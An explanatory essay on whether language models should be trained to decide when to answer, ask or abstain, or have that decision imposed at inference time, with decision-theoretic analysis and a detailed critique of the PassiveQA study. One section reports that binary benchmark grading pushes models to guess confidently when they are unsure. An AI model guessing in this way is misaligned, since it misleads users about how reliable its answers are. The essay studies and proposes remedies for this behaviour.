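# Should a language model be trained to decide when to answer, ask or abstain, or should the decision be imposed at inference time?

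## The decision to answer, ask or abstain, and where it can be made

A large language model can respond to a user's question by answering it, asking for missing information, or abstaining, which means declining to answer. Researchers disagree about how to get a model to choose well among the three. Some hold that developers have to train the choice into the model. Others leave the model as it is and impose the choice at inference time, when the model is running, through an instruction in the prompt or a separate filter on its output.

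*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes the sample question "Who was the first president of the United States?" A model should answer it, because the question is complete and the fact is common in training text. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) supplies cases for the other two actions. In one, a dog owner has a prescription for prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram and wants to know how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner can supply in one message, so the useful reply is to ask for it. Another is the question "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?" The model should abstain, because nobody has chosen a host and nothing the user could add would change that.

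*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) draws the same boundaries formally. It splits the facts that a question requires into those already known and those missing. The model should answer if nothing is missing and the evidence supports a reply, ask if something is missing and the user could plausibly provide it, and abstain if no reply from the user would help. In Baidya's example, a legal assistant is asked "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" It retrieves the correct clause and replies that employees qualify after two years of service. The reply states the law correctly but is wrong for this user, who has worked for fourteen months.

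The right action can also depend on which model is replying. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned about both films should recognise that it cannot tell which one the user means, but a model that has learned about only one has no second interpretation to offer, even though the question is equally ambiguous. A model's knowledge also affects whether it should abstain. Many questions have a good answer that a particular model cannot reliably produce, and most experiments on abstention use such questions.

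Studies define abstention differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that avoids a definitive answer, including a clarifying question. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also includes refusals of harmful requests, which raise different issues and are not part of the dispute about training.

By default, models mostly answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguity, found that typically more than 95% of free-form responses contained an answer, and 80 to 95% contained an answer with neither a refusal nor a question to the user.

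### What gets trained, and where the choice is made

People often conflate two questions in this debate. One is whether anything is trained specifically for the decision to answer, ask or abstain. The other is whether that decision is made inside the answering model, as part of the text it generates, or outside it, by a rule that releases or withholds that text.

The older literature on classifiers that can decline to predict, which goes back to 1970, separates where the decision is made from how it is learned. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) first describes three architectures, in which the component that rejects is separate from the predictor, uses the predictor's output, or is merged with it into one model. It then treats how these components are trained as a separate question. Wen and colleagues sort methods for language models by whether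 they apply at pretraining, alignment or inference. Their inference category includes calibrators trained on a model's internal states to predict its mistakes, so a method can count as inference-time even if it needs thousands of labelled examples.

Crossing the two questions gives four cells.

| | Decision inside the answering model | Decision outside the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing trained for the decision | An instruction in the prompt | A fixed threshold on a raw confidence score |
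| Something trained for the decision | A trained policy: the model's weights change so that it makes the choice while generating | A recalibrated score, a probe or a learned selector |

The system prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues tried belongs in the top left. It tells the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question is underspecified. A stated rule, which is a prompt that gives the payoffs or the confidence required for answering, also belongs there.

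Everything in the right-hand column is an external gate. The simplest kind shows the answer only if a score reaches a threshold. Gates can also have more than two outcomes. Baidya built one by hand that also asks, for instance when a set of heuristics rates the query as too ambiguous.

The methods in the bottom right cell vary widely in the effort they take. Recalibration may involve fitting only two numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether the answer is correct from the model's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the model computes while producing a reply. A learned selector can be as large as the answering model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector on 8,000 pairs of question and candidate answer, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model that had produced the candidates.

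In the table, "nothing trained" means nothing trained for this decision. Nearly every chat model has already gone through several rounds of training after its initial training on raw text, and those rounds affect how readily it declines. The columns show where the decision is made, which can differ from where the information behind it comes from. A probe, for example, takes its signal from inside the model, but the rule that acts on the signal is outside, so an operator can move the threshold without changing the model.

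### How developers train the choice

Supervised finetuning continues training an existing model on pairs of a question and a desired reply. It adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, to make the desired reply more probable. For abstention, the desired replies have to depend on the model being trained. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests R-Tuning, a method that first collects the model's own answers to the training questions. Each training target then gives the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model's answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. These labels go out of date as the model's abilities change.

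In reinforcement learning, the model samples several replies to each question, a scoring rule grades them, and the update makes the better-scoring replies more probable, so no written targets are needed. TruthRL, another method in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for an abstention. Terven and colleagues sample eight replies at a time and compare each reply's score with the average of the others in its group. A reply that is never sampled cannot be rewarded, so if a model hardly ever abstains, training has few abstentions to reinforce.

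Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources needed for either kind of training by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added ones. They can be used for methods in both columns of the table. Terven and colleagues used them to alter the answering model in one set of runs and to build the separate selector in another.

### Measuring the decision

Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The two need to be reported together.

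Suppose 60 of the questions are answerable, 20 lack a fact that the user could supply, and 20 have no answer. For simplicity, suppose also that the model gets every answerable question right and that any direct answer to the other 40 counts as wrong. System A answers everything. System B is the same model with a random half of its answers replaced by "I don't know". System C answers 50 questions, 45 of them answerable. It asks about 20, correctly in 14 cases, and abstains on the remaining 30, correctly in 17.

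| | A: answers everything | B: withholds half at random | C: chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Right / wrong answers | 60 / 40 | 30 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Risk | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Utility at a threshold of 0.75 | −0.150 | −0.075 | +0.075 |
| Recall for abstaining | 0% | 50% | 85% |
| Macro F1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

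B's rate of wrong answers per question, which many papers report as the hallucination rate, is half of A's, even though B makes no better decisions and just flips a coin. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual scores and give an example where two of them disagree. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) and the second has the higher overall accuracy (72% against 4.95%), but neither score shows which model abstains better.

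Their remedy is to compare the risk of two methods at matched coverage, which means that both answer the same share of questions. B and C both answer half, so the difference between 40% and 10% reflects which questions they answered. An external gate's coverage is easy to adjust by moving the threshold. A trained policy usually has a single answer rate, so the experimenter sets the gate to that rate before comparing the two.

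Utility puts a price on errors. In the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues, a threshold τ between 0 and 1 sets the payoffs. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores zero, so that answering pays on average only when the chance of being right exceeds τ. For N questions with C correct and E wrong answers,

$$U_\tau = \frac{(1-\tau)\,C - \tau E}{N}.$$

At τ = 0.75, each error cancels three correct answers. System C scores slightly above zero. Its questions to the user count as zero, like abstentions, because the rule has no separate penalty for asking. B still scores higher than A, because a system that loses points on average loses fewer by answering less. A utility below zero can therefore rise just because the system abstains more often, and the baseline to beat is a system that always abstains, which scores exactly zero.

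Recall for an action is the share of the questions calling for that action on which the system takes it. C abstains on 17 of the 20 unanswerable questions, a recall of 85%. Precision is how often an action is right when the system takes it. C abstains 30 times and is right 17 times, a precision of 57%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.68 for C's abstaining, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the three actions. A system that always answers gets a low macro F1. A takes the right action on 60 of 100 questions yet scores only 0.25, because its F1 for asking and for abstaining is zero. But B's coin flips raise recall for abstaining to 50% and slightly raise macro F1, so neither recall nor macro F1 replaces a comparison at equal coverage. Two systems with equal coverage can still divide the remaining questions quite differently between asking and abstaining, and only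 the measures for each action show that difference.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. The experimenter shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next token. These scores can be poorly calibrated. If only 60 of every 100 answers with a P(True) of 0.9 are correct, the model is overconfident, and a gate that releases answers scoring above 0.75 will release all 100.

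Recalibration corrects the scale with labelled examples. Terven and colleagues take the difference *z* between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" and fit two numbers, α and β, on 500 questions set aside for the purpose:

$$p_{\text{raw}} = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta),$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After a good fit the 0.9 becomes roughly 0.6, and the gate withholds those answers. As long as α is positive, the order of the answers stays the same. Recalibration thus matters when somebody fixes the threshold in advance, and it makes no difference at matched coverage, where only the ranking counts. To improve the ranking takes a better score, which is what probes and learned selectors are for.

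### Two strengths of the claim

Baidya defends the strong form of the case for training, that competent choice among the three actions "cannot be achieved at inference time". Baidya argues that pretraining gives a model a strong disposition to answer, which no later signal can override without changing the parameters that encode it. The weak form is that training usually works better. Zhang and colleagues start from a similar position. They grant that training a model to abstain can work better than an external gate, but the answer rate is then fixed once training ends.

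A single inference-time method that answers, asks and abstains competently would refute the strong form. The weak form allows exceptions, and testing it requires comparisons that start from the same model and hold coverage equal. Many of the most careful comparisons, including those of Zhang and colleagues and of Terven and colleagues, cover only answering and abstaining, so there is less evidence about asking.

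The strong form's meaning also depends on what counts as "inference time". The survey by Wen and colleagues counts a trained probe on an unmodified model as an inference-time method. Under that definition, the strong form claims that the answering model's own weights have to change, so it is about the columns of the table. If any training disqualifies a method from being inference-time, the claim is about the rows, and a learned selector attached to an unmodified model would support it. Baidya's own remedy is a finetuned planner, which chooses the action and leaves other components to carry it out. That puts it in the bottom right cell, next to the learned selectors.

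## What decision theory implies for thresholds and for training

The strong case for training is a claim about what is possible, so decision theory can test part of it without an experiment. The basic rule comes from work on character recognition by machine. Chow (1957) treated this task as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 Chow showed that the best trade-off between errors and rejections comes from accepting the most likely reading if its probability reaches a threshold and rejecting it otherwise. Researchers still use this cost-based model, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) describes its goal as minimising expected loss.

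For a language model, let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost L points and an abstention score 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, giving it is worth on average

$$V(p) = p - L(1-p) = (1+L)\,p - L,$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Terven and colleagues divide the same payoffs by 1 + L, where L is the penalty, so their rule leads to the same decisions but different scores. At a threshold of 0.9, a utility of 0.10 on the penalty scale is 0.01 on theirs.

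The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. Suppose a system estimates p at 0.9 when it is really 0.6. With L = 3, it will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. The average loss is much smaller when the true p is close to the threshold. At a true p of 0.74, for example, answering loses only 0.04 points.

### Why grading without a penalty rewards guessing

If L is 0, the threshold is also 0, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep guessing after developers have tried to train them not to. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", and developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by those scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper used this grading.

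The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a short proof. The test-taker knows the scoring rule but not the answer, so it has only beliefs about which reply the grader will accept. Abstaining scores 0 whatever the right answer is. Some other reply must score 1, and there are finitely many plausible replies, so at least one of them has a positive chance of being right. That reply has a higher expected score than abstaining, even if it is a blind guess at a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

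Kalai and colleagues tested a simple filter in which a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the filter lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer (L = 1) from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. Per 100 questions, the filter removed roughly 10 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, which lowers the score at L = 0 but raises it at L = 1. The other three models tested, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, also lost accuracy and gained on the penalised score.

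They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. In the 2025 preprint, the model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (The preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, which Moon (2026) used when testing the wording in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.) The 2026 version instead gives credit for abstaining. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each payoff and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, so the best decisions are the same.

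If the penalty is hidden, a model tuned to one value will do worse on another, so in general no single model is best for every value. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can in principle be best at every value by abstaining more as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and evaluators can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. In their test, four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

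This argument explains why developers end up with models that guess. It gives no reason to think that only further training can stop the guessing, and the consistency filter involved no training.

### The value of asking

Chow's rule covers two actions. To add a third, let a question to the user cost c points for the delay and effort. After the reply, the model again chooses between answering and abstaining, now with a new probability p′. Since it can always abstain for 0, asking is worth

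$$V_{\text{ask}} = -c + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, V(p'))\big].$$

If L = 3 and p = 0.6, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and abstaining scores 0. Suppose asking a question lowers the score by 0.1 and has a 0.8 chance of raising p to 0.9, where answering has an expected score of 0.6. Otherwise, the model abstains. Asking then has an expected score of −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38. If no reply could help, asking only lowers the score by 0.1.

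| L = 3, p = 0.6 | Answer | Abstain | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can probably supply what is missing | −0.6 | 0 | 0.38 | Ask |
| No reply could help | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | Abstain |

In the first row, the model's average chance of being right after asking is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, up from 0.6. This chance can rise because the reply may change the model's answer. In the *Jungle Book* example, a model that knows both films and considers them equally likely has a 0.5 chance of naming the right actor. Once the user says which film they mean, that chance is close to 1.

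The two rows have the same confidence but call for different actions, so a single confidence threshold cannot correctly choose between answering, asking and abstaining. Adding a second threshold, so that the model asks when its confidence is in a middle band, doesn't help because both rows still fall in the same band.

The option of asking also changes when the model should answer. At p = 0.8, answering is worth 0.2, so under Chow's rule the model should answer. But asking the question from the first row is still worth 0.38, so answering is the best action only when p exceeds 0.845.

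To choose among answering, asking and abstaining, a system also needs to estimate how likely the user's reply to a question is to help, and by how much. A gate can include such an estimate; Baidya's hand-built gate, for instance, used an ambiguity score alongside its other rules. A trained policy needs the same information, even if it never computes it as an explicit number.

The incentive argument doesn't cover ambiguous prompts, because Kalai and colleagues define an error by the prompt and the response alone. They acknowledge that this leaves out a user who asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about cellphones. Binary grading also gives a clarifying question the same 0 as an abstention, so selecting a model for accuracy rewards asking no more than abstaining.

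### What follows from how a gate is built

Raising the threshold on an external gate with fixed scores cannot make it answer more questions, because every answer that scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.75. A model that makes the decision itself may not behave this way, so Moon uses this property as a test. If a model's beliefs do not depend on the stated threshold, its coverage cannot rise with the threshold, and it cannot answer a question at 0.9 that it declined at 0.75. A gate always passes this test, even if its decisions are poor. In the notation of Terven and colleagues, utility at a fixed threshold τ equals coverage × (1 − risk − τ), so a gate does better than always abstaining only if the share of released answers that are correct exceeds τ.

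The gate also leaves the answers unchanged, which limits how good its results can be. If a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, a perfect gate releases only those 60 answers. Any gate that releases 80 must let through at least 20 wrong answers, a risk of at least 25%, however good its score is. Doing better requires better answers, which might come from finetuning, retrieved documents or the user's reply to a question. Some methods that require no training can also improve the answers. When the stated threshold was 0, Kalai and colleagues replaced their filter with a prompt that had the model pick the better of its two answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.73.

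Recalibration, like any increasing rescaling, keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't change the risk at each level of coverage. Suppose 50 answers all have a raw score of 0.9 and 30 of them are correct. At L = 3, releasing them earns 30 points for the correct answers and loses 60 for the wrong ones. Recalibration lowers their score to 0.6, so a gate at 0.75 withholds all 50 and avoids the net loss of 30 points. But no function of the raw score can separate the 30 correct answers from the 20 wrong ones.

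More labels do not change this if they are used only to rescale the score. Terven and colleagues included a control that refitted the original score on the 8,000 labelled examples used to train their selector, then recalibrated it. Two linear rescalings in a row are equivalent to one, so the control could not learn anything new about the questions or answers, whereas the selector could because it was trained on their text.

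### What conformal thresholds guarantee

Unlike Chow's threshold, which depends on the penalty for an error, a conformal threshold depends on a limit the operator sets for the rate of wrong answers released. The operator collects labelled questions and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the rate within that limit after a small correction for sample size. With 999 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers, because the correction counts the next question as a possible fiftieth error, and 50 out of 1,000 is 5%.

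The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 questions is equally likely. The new question is then no more likely than any other to be among the 50, so the chance that the gate releases a wrong answer to it is at most 5%. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the threshold is then high and the gate releases few answers. The guarantee can fail if the operator calibrates the gate on trivia and then uses it for legal questions.

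The 5% limit caps wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the gate leaves unanswered. As Terven and colleagues point out, it does not bound the error rate among released answers. If the gate answers half of the questions, up to 10% of its answers can be wrong, and if it answers a tenth, up to 50% can be. A gate can therefore stay within the limit and still score lower at L = 3 than a system that always abstains.

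### What remains of the strong claim

The limit on ranking applies to each particular score, so a different gate can use a better signal, such as agreement between several answers or the model's hidden states.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's comparison at every token of a model's reasoning. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping early earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The system stops when the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer, given the text so far, falls below that reward. The paper estimates this probability with a probe of about 10,000 parameters on the hidden states of Qwen2.5 and Phi-3. At an abstention rate of 90% on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Phi-3 answered 64% of the remaining problems correctly with this rule and 34% with the baseline methods. Qwen2.5 answered 91%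 correctly with the rule and 75% with the best baseline.

They also prove that, with the exact probability, this rule does at least as well as never stopping. Their strongest result assumes that no other always-answering model can beat the base model and that there is no penalty for departing from a reference model. Under these assumptions, adding the rule to the base model does at least as well as any policy that can abstain, trained or not. Real models are not optimal in this sense and real probes make mistakes, so the theorem doesn't show that gates do better in practice. But it does rule out a general advantage for putting the decision inside the model.

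A trained policy can serve as a gate. A developer could finetune a copy of the model to choose among the actions, run the copy on each question, and release the original model's answer only when the copy chooses to answer. When the copy chooses to ask, the system could show the copy's question to the user. Running two models takes more compute but leaves the original model's weights unchanged. Terven and colleagues note that the analyses of R-Tuning also used the finetuned model to score answers from a separate generator. The strong claim therefore fails in theory if it means that the answering model's own weights have to change, but theory leaves open whether something has to be trained for the decision.

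Baidya's argument from pretraining faces a similar problem. Kalai and colleagues do prove that pretraining pushes models towards error, even when the training text contains none. They compare generating text with the task of classifying statements as valid or invalid, and derive

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta,$$

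where 𝒱 is the set of valid texts, ℰ is the set of plausible but wrong ones, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's output and the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, for example, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But the bound says little once δ is large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else, which makes no such errors. Replacing wrong answers with abstentions likewise increases δ, whether new weights or an external gate do the replacing.

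A model trained to make the decision still needs a usable estimate of p, because the best policy has to separate the questions with p above the threshold from those below it. Moon lists three requirements for following a stated threshold: abstention must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. Finetuning can make abstention available and may teach the model to apply the threshold, but it cannot make the model select questions using information it lacks. In the earlier example, the model gets 30 of the 50 questions right. If it cannot tell those 50 apart, the best trained policy at L = 3 abstains on all of them, as the recalibrated gate does.

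Training can also build in a fixed penalty for errors. TruthRL's default rewards correspond to L = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. A policy that maximized these rewards would answer whenever it had a 60% chance of being right, and a user whose penalty for an error is 3 points would lose an average of 0.6 points on each such answer. Developers can vary the threshold during training and state it in the prompt, but the model then has to learn to apply it.

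## A finetuned planner compared with three retrieval pipelines

The claim that inference-time methods have a ceiling comes from PassiveQA, which Baidya published in April 2026. Baidya built three question-answering pipelines around a model that had not been trained to decide when to answer, ask or abstain, then finetuned a planner to make that decision. The planner scored much higher, and Baidya concluded that the best pipeline marks "a clear upper bound on what can be achieved without model-level adaptation".

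All three pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages related to the question in a document collection and a language model replies using them. The questions come from four existing datasets, including *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles. Baidya converted each dataset's labels into the three actions.

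| Dataset | Answer | Ask | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShARC (government policy rules) | The rule gives a yes or no | The system needs another fact from the user | The rule is irrelevant to the question |
| QuAC (conversations about Wikipedia articles) | Other answered questions | The person answering encouraged a follow-up | The article has no answer |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several passages) | All questions | None | None |
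| ContractNLI (claims about confidentiality agreements) | The contract supports or contradicts the claim | None | The contract does not mention the matter |

### The three pipelines

The plain pipeline searches for the passages closest in meaning to the question. It passes them, with the question and any earlier conversation, to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The pipeline relies only on a system prompt to get the model to choose one of the three actions.

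The enhanced pipeline keeps that arrangement and improves the search. It indexes single sentences as well as longer chunks, adds keyword matching, rewrites unclear questions, splits complex ones into parts, and reorders and shortens the passages it finds. A second prompt then has Mistral check its choice of action. This self-reflection changed the choice in 12.7% of cases.

The hard gate chooses the action before Mistral writes a reply. It computes four scores from the question and the retrieved passages:

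- Confidence is the highest relevance score that a ranking model gives to any passage.
- Term overlap is the share of the question's content words that appear in the passages.
- Ambiguity combines five heuristics.
- Conflict measures how dissimilar the top four passages are.

The gate also prompts a language model to classify the question as answerable, in need of clarification, or not answerable. It then applies six rules in order and stops at the first that fits.

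| Order | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conflict above 0.70 | Ask |
| 2 | Confidence below 0.35 and term overlap below 0.30 | Abstain |
| 3 | Ambiguity above 0.45 | Ask |
| 4 | Classifier: not answerable | Abstain |
| 5 | Classifier: needs clarification | Ask |
| 6 | None of the above | Answer |

The gate thus has separate signals for asking and abstaining, which a single confidence threshold cannot provide, but both signals are crude. Two passages can be dissimilar without contradicting each other. Many HotpotQA questions need passages on two different subjects, so they could trigger the first rule even though the right action is to answer. The confidence score measures whether a passage is relevant, not the probability that Mistral's answer will be correct.

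### The planner

The planner is another copy of Mistral-7B, finetuned to read a structured description of each question. Part of that description comes from a knowledge graph, a network of named entities joined by relations. A parser extracted the relations from the documents as triples such as "Bloc Party, release, Silent Alarm". Baidya then adjusted the graph using each question's correct action. Relations connected to the question gained weight if the action was Answer, gained a little if it was Ask, and lost weight if it was Abstain. For Ask questions, Baidya also added placeholder nodes for missing information.

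For each question, the planner receives the earlier conversation, the facts already known, up to 12 triples from the graph and a list of missing variables. In one example, the user asks "Am I eligible for the pension plan?" and the missing variables are employment type and years of service. The planner writes four steps of reasoning, a decision and a one-sentence justification, plus a question for the user if it decides to ask.

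Baidya trained the planner with two passes over 9,000 examples, using low-rank adapters that have about 83 million weights, 1.15% of the total. The training targets include reasoning steps that Baidya filled in from templates, so the planner learned the format of the reasoning along with the decision.

When the system runs, the planner passes its decision to one of three agents, which answers, asks or declines. The answering agent uses the enhanced pipeline's search but does not choose whether to answer, so PassiveQA does not test a model that decides while writing its own answer.

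### The results

Baidya reports testing each pipeline on 900 questions, 300 for each action, and the planner on 5,218 questions from a different, filtered set.

| | Plain | Enhanced | Hard gate | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 35.3% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy of the decision | 34.0% | 34.0% | 38.0% | – |
| Recall for asking | 2.0% | 12.0% | 40.0% | – |
| Recall for abstaining | 26.0% | 9.0% | 13.3% | 58.1% |
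| Coverage | 67.3% | 78.7% | 54.0% | – |
| Hallucination rate | 42.7% | 51.7% | 33.8% | – |

Choosing an action at random would give about 33% for both accuracy and macro F1 on a balanced test. The plain and enhanced pipelines had a macro F1 below that, and the gate's was barely above it.

The hallucination rates match the share of all questions that a pipeline answered when the label was Ask or Abstain. They don't depend on whether the answers were true. Dividing them by coverage gives the share of answered questions that the pipeline should have left unanswered: 63% for the plain pipeline, 66% for the enhanced one and 63% for the gate. A system that answered everything would be at 67%. The gate's lower hallucination rate therefore comes almost entirely from answering fewer questions, as it does for the coin-flipping System B.

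Baidya reports per-action F1 scores for the planner but not for the gate. The gate's scores can be estimated from its recall, coverage, error counts and macro F1.

| F1 | Hard gate (approximate) | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 46% | 71.2% |
| Ask | 41% | 32.6% |
| Abstain | 19% | 63.4% |

The planner's advantage is in answering and abstaining. Its F1 for asking is lower than the gate's and lower than the roughly 36% that random choice would give on its test set. Every clarifying question it produced was well formed, but that does not show whether it asked at the right time.

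The planner also chose the right action on 78.4% of single-turn questions but only 25.6% of questions asked later in a conversation. Baidya attributes the gap to a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the planner's input, which cut off much of the conversation. That is plausible because a question such as "Did she win any awards for that performance?" is hard to interpret without the earlier turns. Noisy labels could also contribute.

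### Correct labels in the planner's inputs

The planner's inputs contain clues to the correct action. Baidya used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list the known and missing variables for most questions, with a rule that Answer questions always get an empty list of missing variables. The planner's test questions have 0.80 missing variables on average, and 24.2% of them are Answer questions, so the others must average about one each. A planner could do well by learning never to answer when the list has an entry.

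The graph context depends on the label too. Baidya's procedure keeps any nearby placeholders for missing information in the context for Ask questions but removes them for Answer questions. It also discards the 14,386 Answer questions for which the graph supplied no context, nearly half of all the Answer questions in the balanced dataset. About 39% of the planner's test questions have no graph triples, and none of those should have the label Answer.

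The placeholder filter may not have worked perfectly. In one error Baidya describes, the planner should answer whether a contract lets the receiving party share confidential information with employees. But the graph context contains a placeholder, and the planner asks a question instead.

The test labels may also have influenced the graph. Baidya describes adjusting the graph's weights using the labels of the whole dataset, before dividing the questions into training, validation and test sets. Baidya kept each conversation within one set, which prevents the planner from training on test conversations but does not remove any influence the test labels had on the graph.

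In PassiveQA, the planner gets a list that already reflects the correct action, while the pipelines get only the question, the conversation and the passages. In real use, nobody knows the correct action in advance, so a system would have to work out what is missing from the question and the documents, which is much of the difficulty in deciding whether to ask.

Baidya did not give the planner's inputs to any model that hadn't been finetuned. Running the original Mistral on them would have shown how much of the gain came from finetuning and how much from the inputs. A hand-written rule using the missing-variables list would have been an even simpler control. Without either control, the difference between 35.3% and 55.6% combines the effects of finetuning, richer inputs and a different test set.

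### What the Ask labels measure

Many Ask labels in PassiveQA do not mark questions that need clarification. In the QuAC conversations, one person asks about a Wikipedia article that only the other person can read. Choi and colleagues let the person answering encourage a follow-up after each reply, to steer the other person towards the article's important or interesting parts. The person answering is encouraging the user to ask more, whereas Ask in PassiveQA means that the system should ask the user a question.

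The QuAC question "What year did the invasion happen?" can be answered without clarification, and the reply is 1169. But if the person answering also encouraged a follow-up, Baidya's conversion would label the question Ask, and a pipeline that answered it correctly would count as hallucinating.

The published totals imply that most Ask labels in the merged collection came from this signal. HotpotQA and ContractNLI have no Ask labels, and ShARC can account for at most about 6,800 of the roughly 45,500. Baidya later rebalanced and filtered the data, so the share in the final tests may differ.

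One of Baidya's sample training targets shows the problem. The user asks "How did the album sell?", and the missing-variables list contains "sales performance". The target reply asks the user to specify the album's sales performance, which is what the user wanted to know. By Baidya's definition, the system should ask only if the user could plausibly supply what is missing.

These labels could also favour a trained planner because they depend partly on the dataset. Every HotpotQA question is labelled Answer, and no ContractNLI question is labelled Ask. A model trained on the four datasets can learn to recognise which one a question comes from and use that to narrow down the action. An untrained model doesn't have this advantage, however well it detects missing information.

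### Figures that do not match

In the discussion, Baidya gives the plain pipeline a recall of 12% for asking and 9% for abstaining, but the results table lists 2% and 26%. Baidya probably attributed the enhanced pipeline's results to the plain one, because the recall figures in the discussion match the enhanced pipeline's, and the error counts beside them yield its coverage and hallucination rate. This affects the comparison with the planner. If the table is right, the plain pipeline has the best recall for abstaining of the three pipelines, and its 26% is about twice the gate's 13.3%.

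The size of the tests is also unclear. Baidya reports 300 questions per action, but gives error counts out of 100 per action for the plain pipeline and out of 150 for the gate. For the planner, Baidya reports 15 errors among 30 Ask questions, although the test set contains 2,025 of them. Some of the analysis may use much smaller samples.

The abstract attributes a reduction in hallucination to the planner. However, the results table lists the reduced rate, 33.8%, for the hard gate, and the planner's results include no hallucination rate.

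The planner's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. Its accuracies of 78.4% on single-turn questions and 25.6% on multi-turn questions give about 47.5% overall, weighted by the mix of questions in the test set. But the F1 scores and the recall for abstaining are possible only if overall accuracy on the same questions is at least 50%.

### Whether the results show a ceiling

Baidya calls the planner a proof of concept and expects longer inputs and more training data to improve it. The conclusion describes the results as indicative rather than definitive, but the abstract presents them as strong evidence that the decision must be learned in training.

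The study does show that these three pipelines, with these prompts and hand-set thresholds, did poorly on these labels. It also gives some evidence that better search alone does not make a model more careful, since the enhanced pipeline answered more questions than the plain one but its decisions were no more accurate. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar effect in older commercial models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it.

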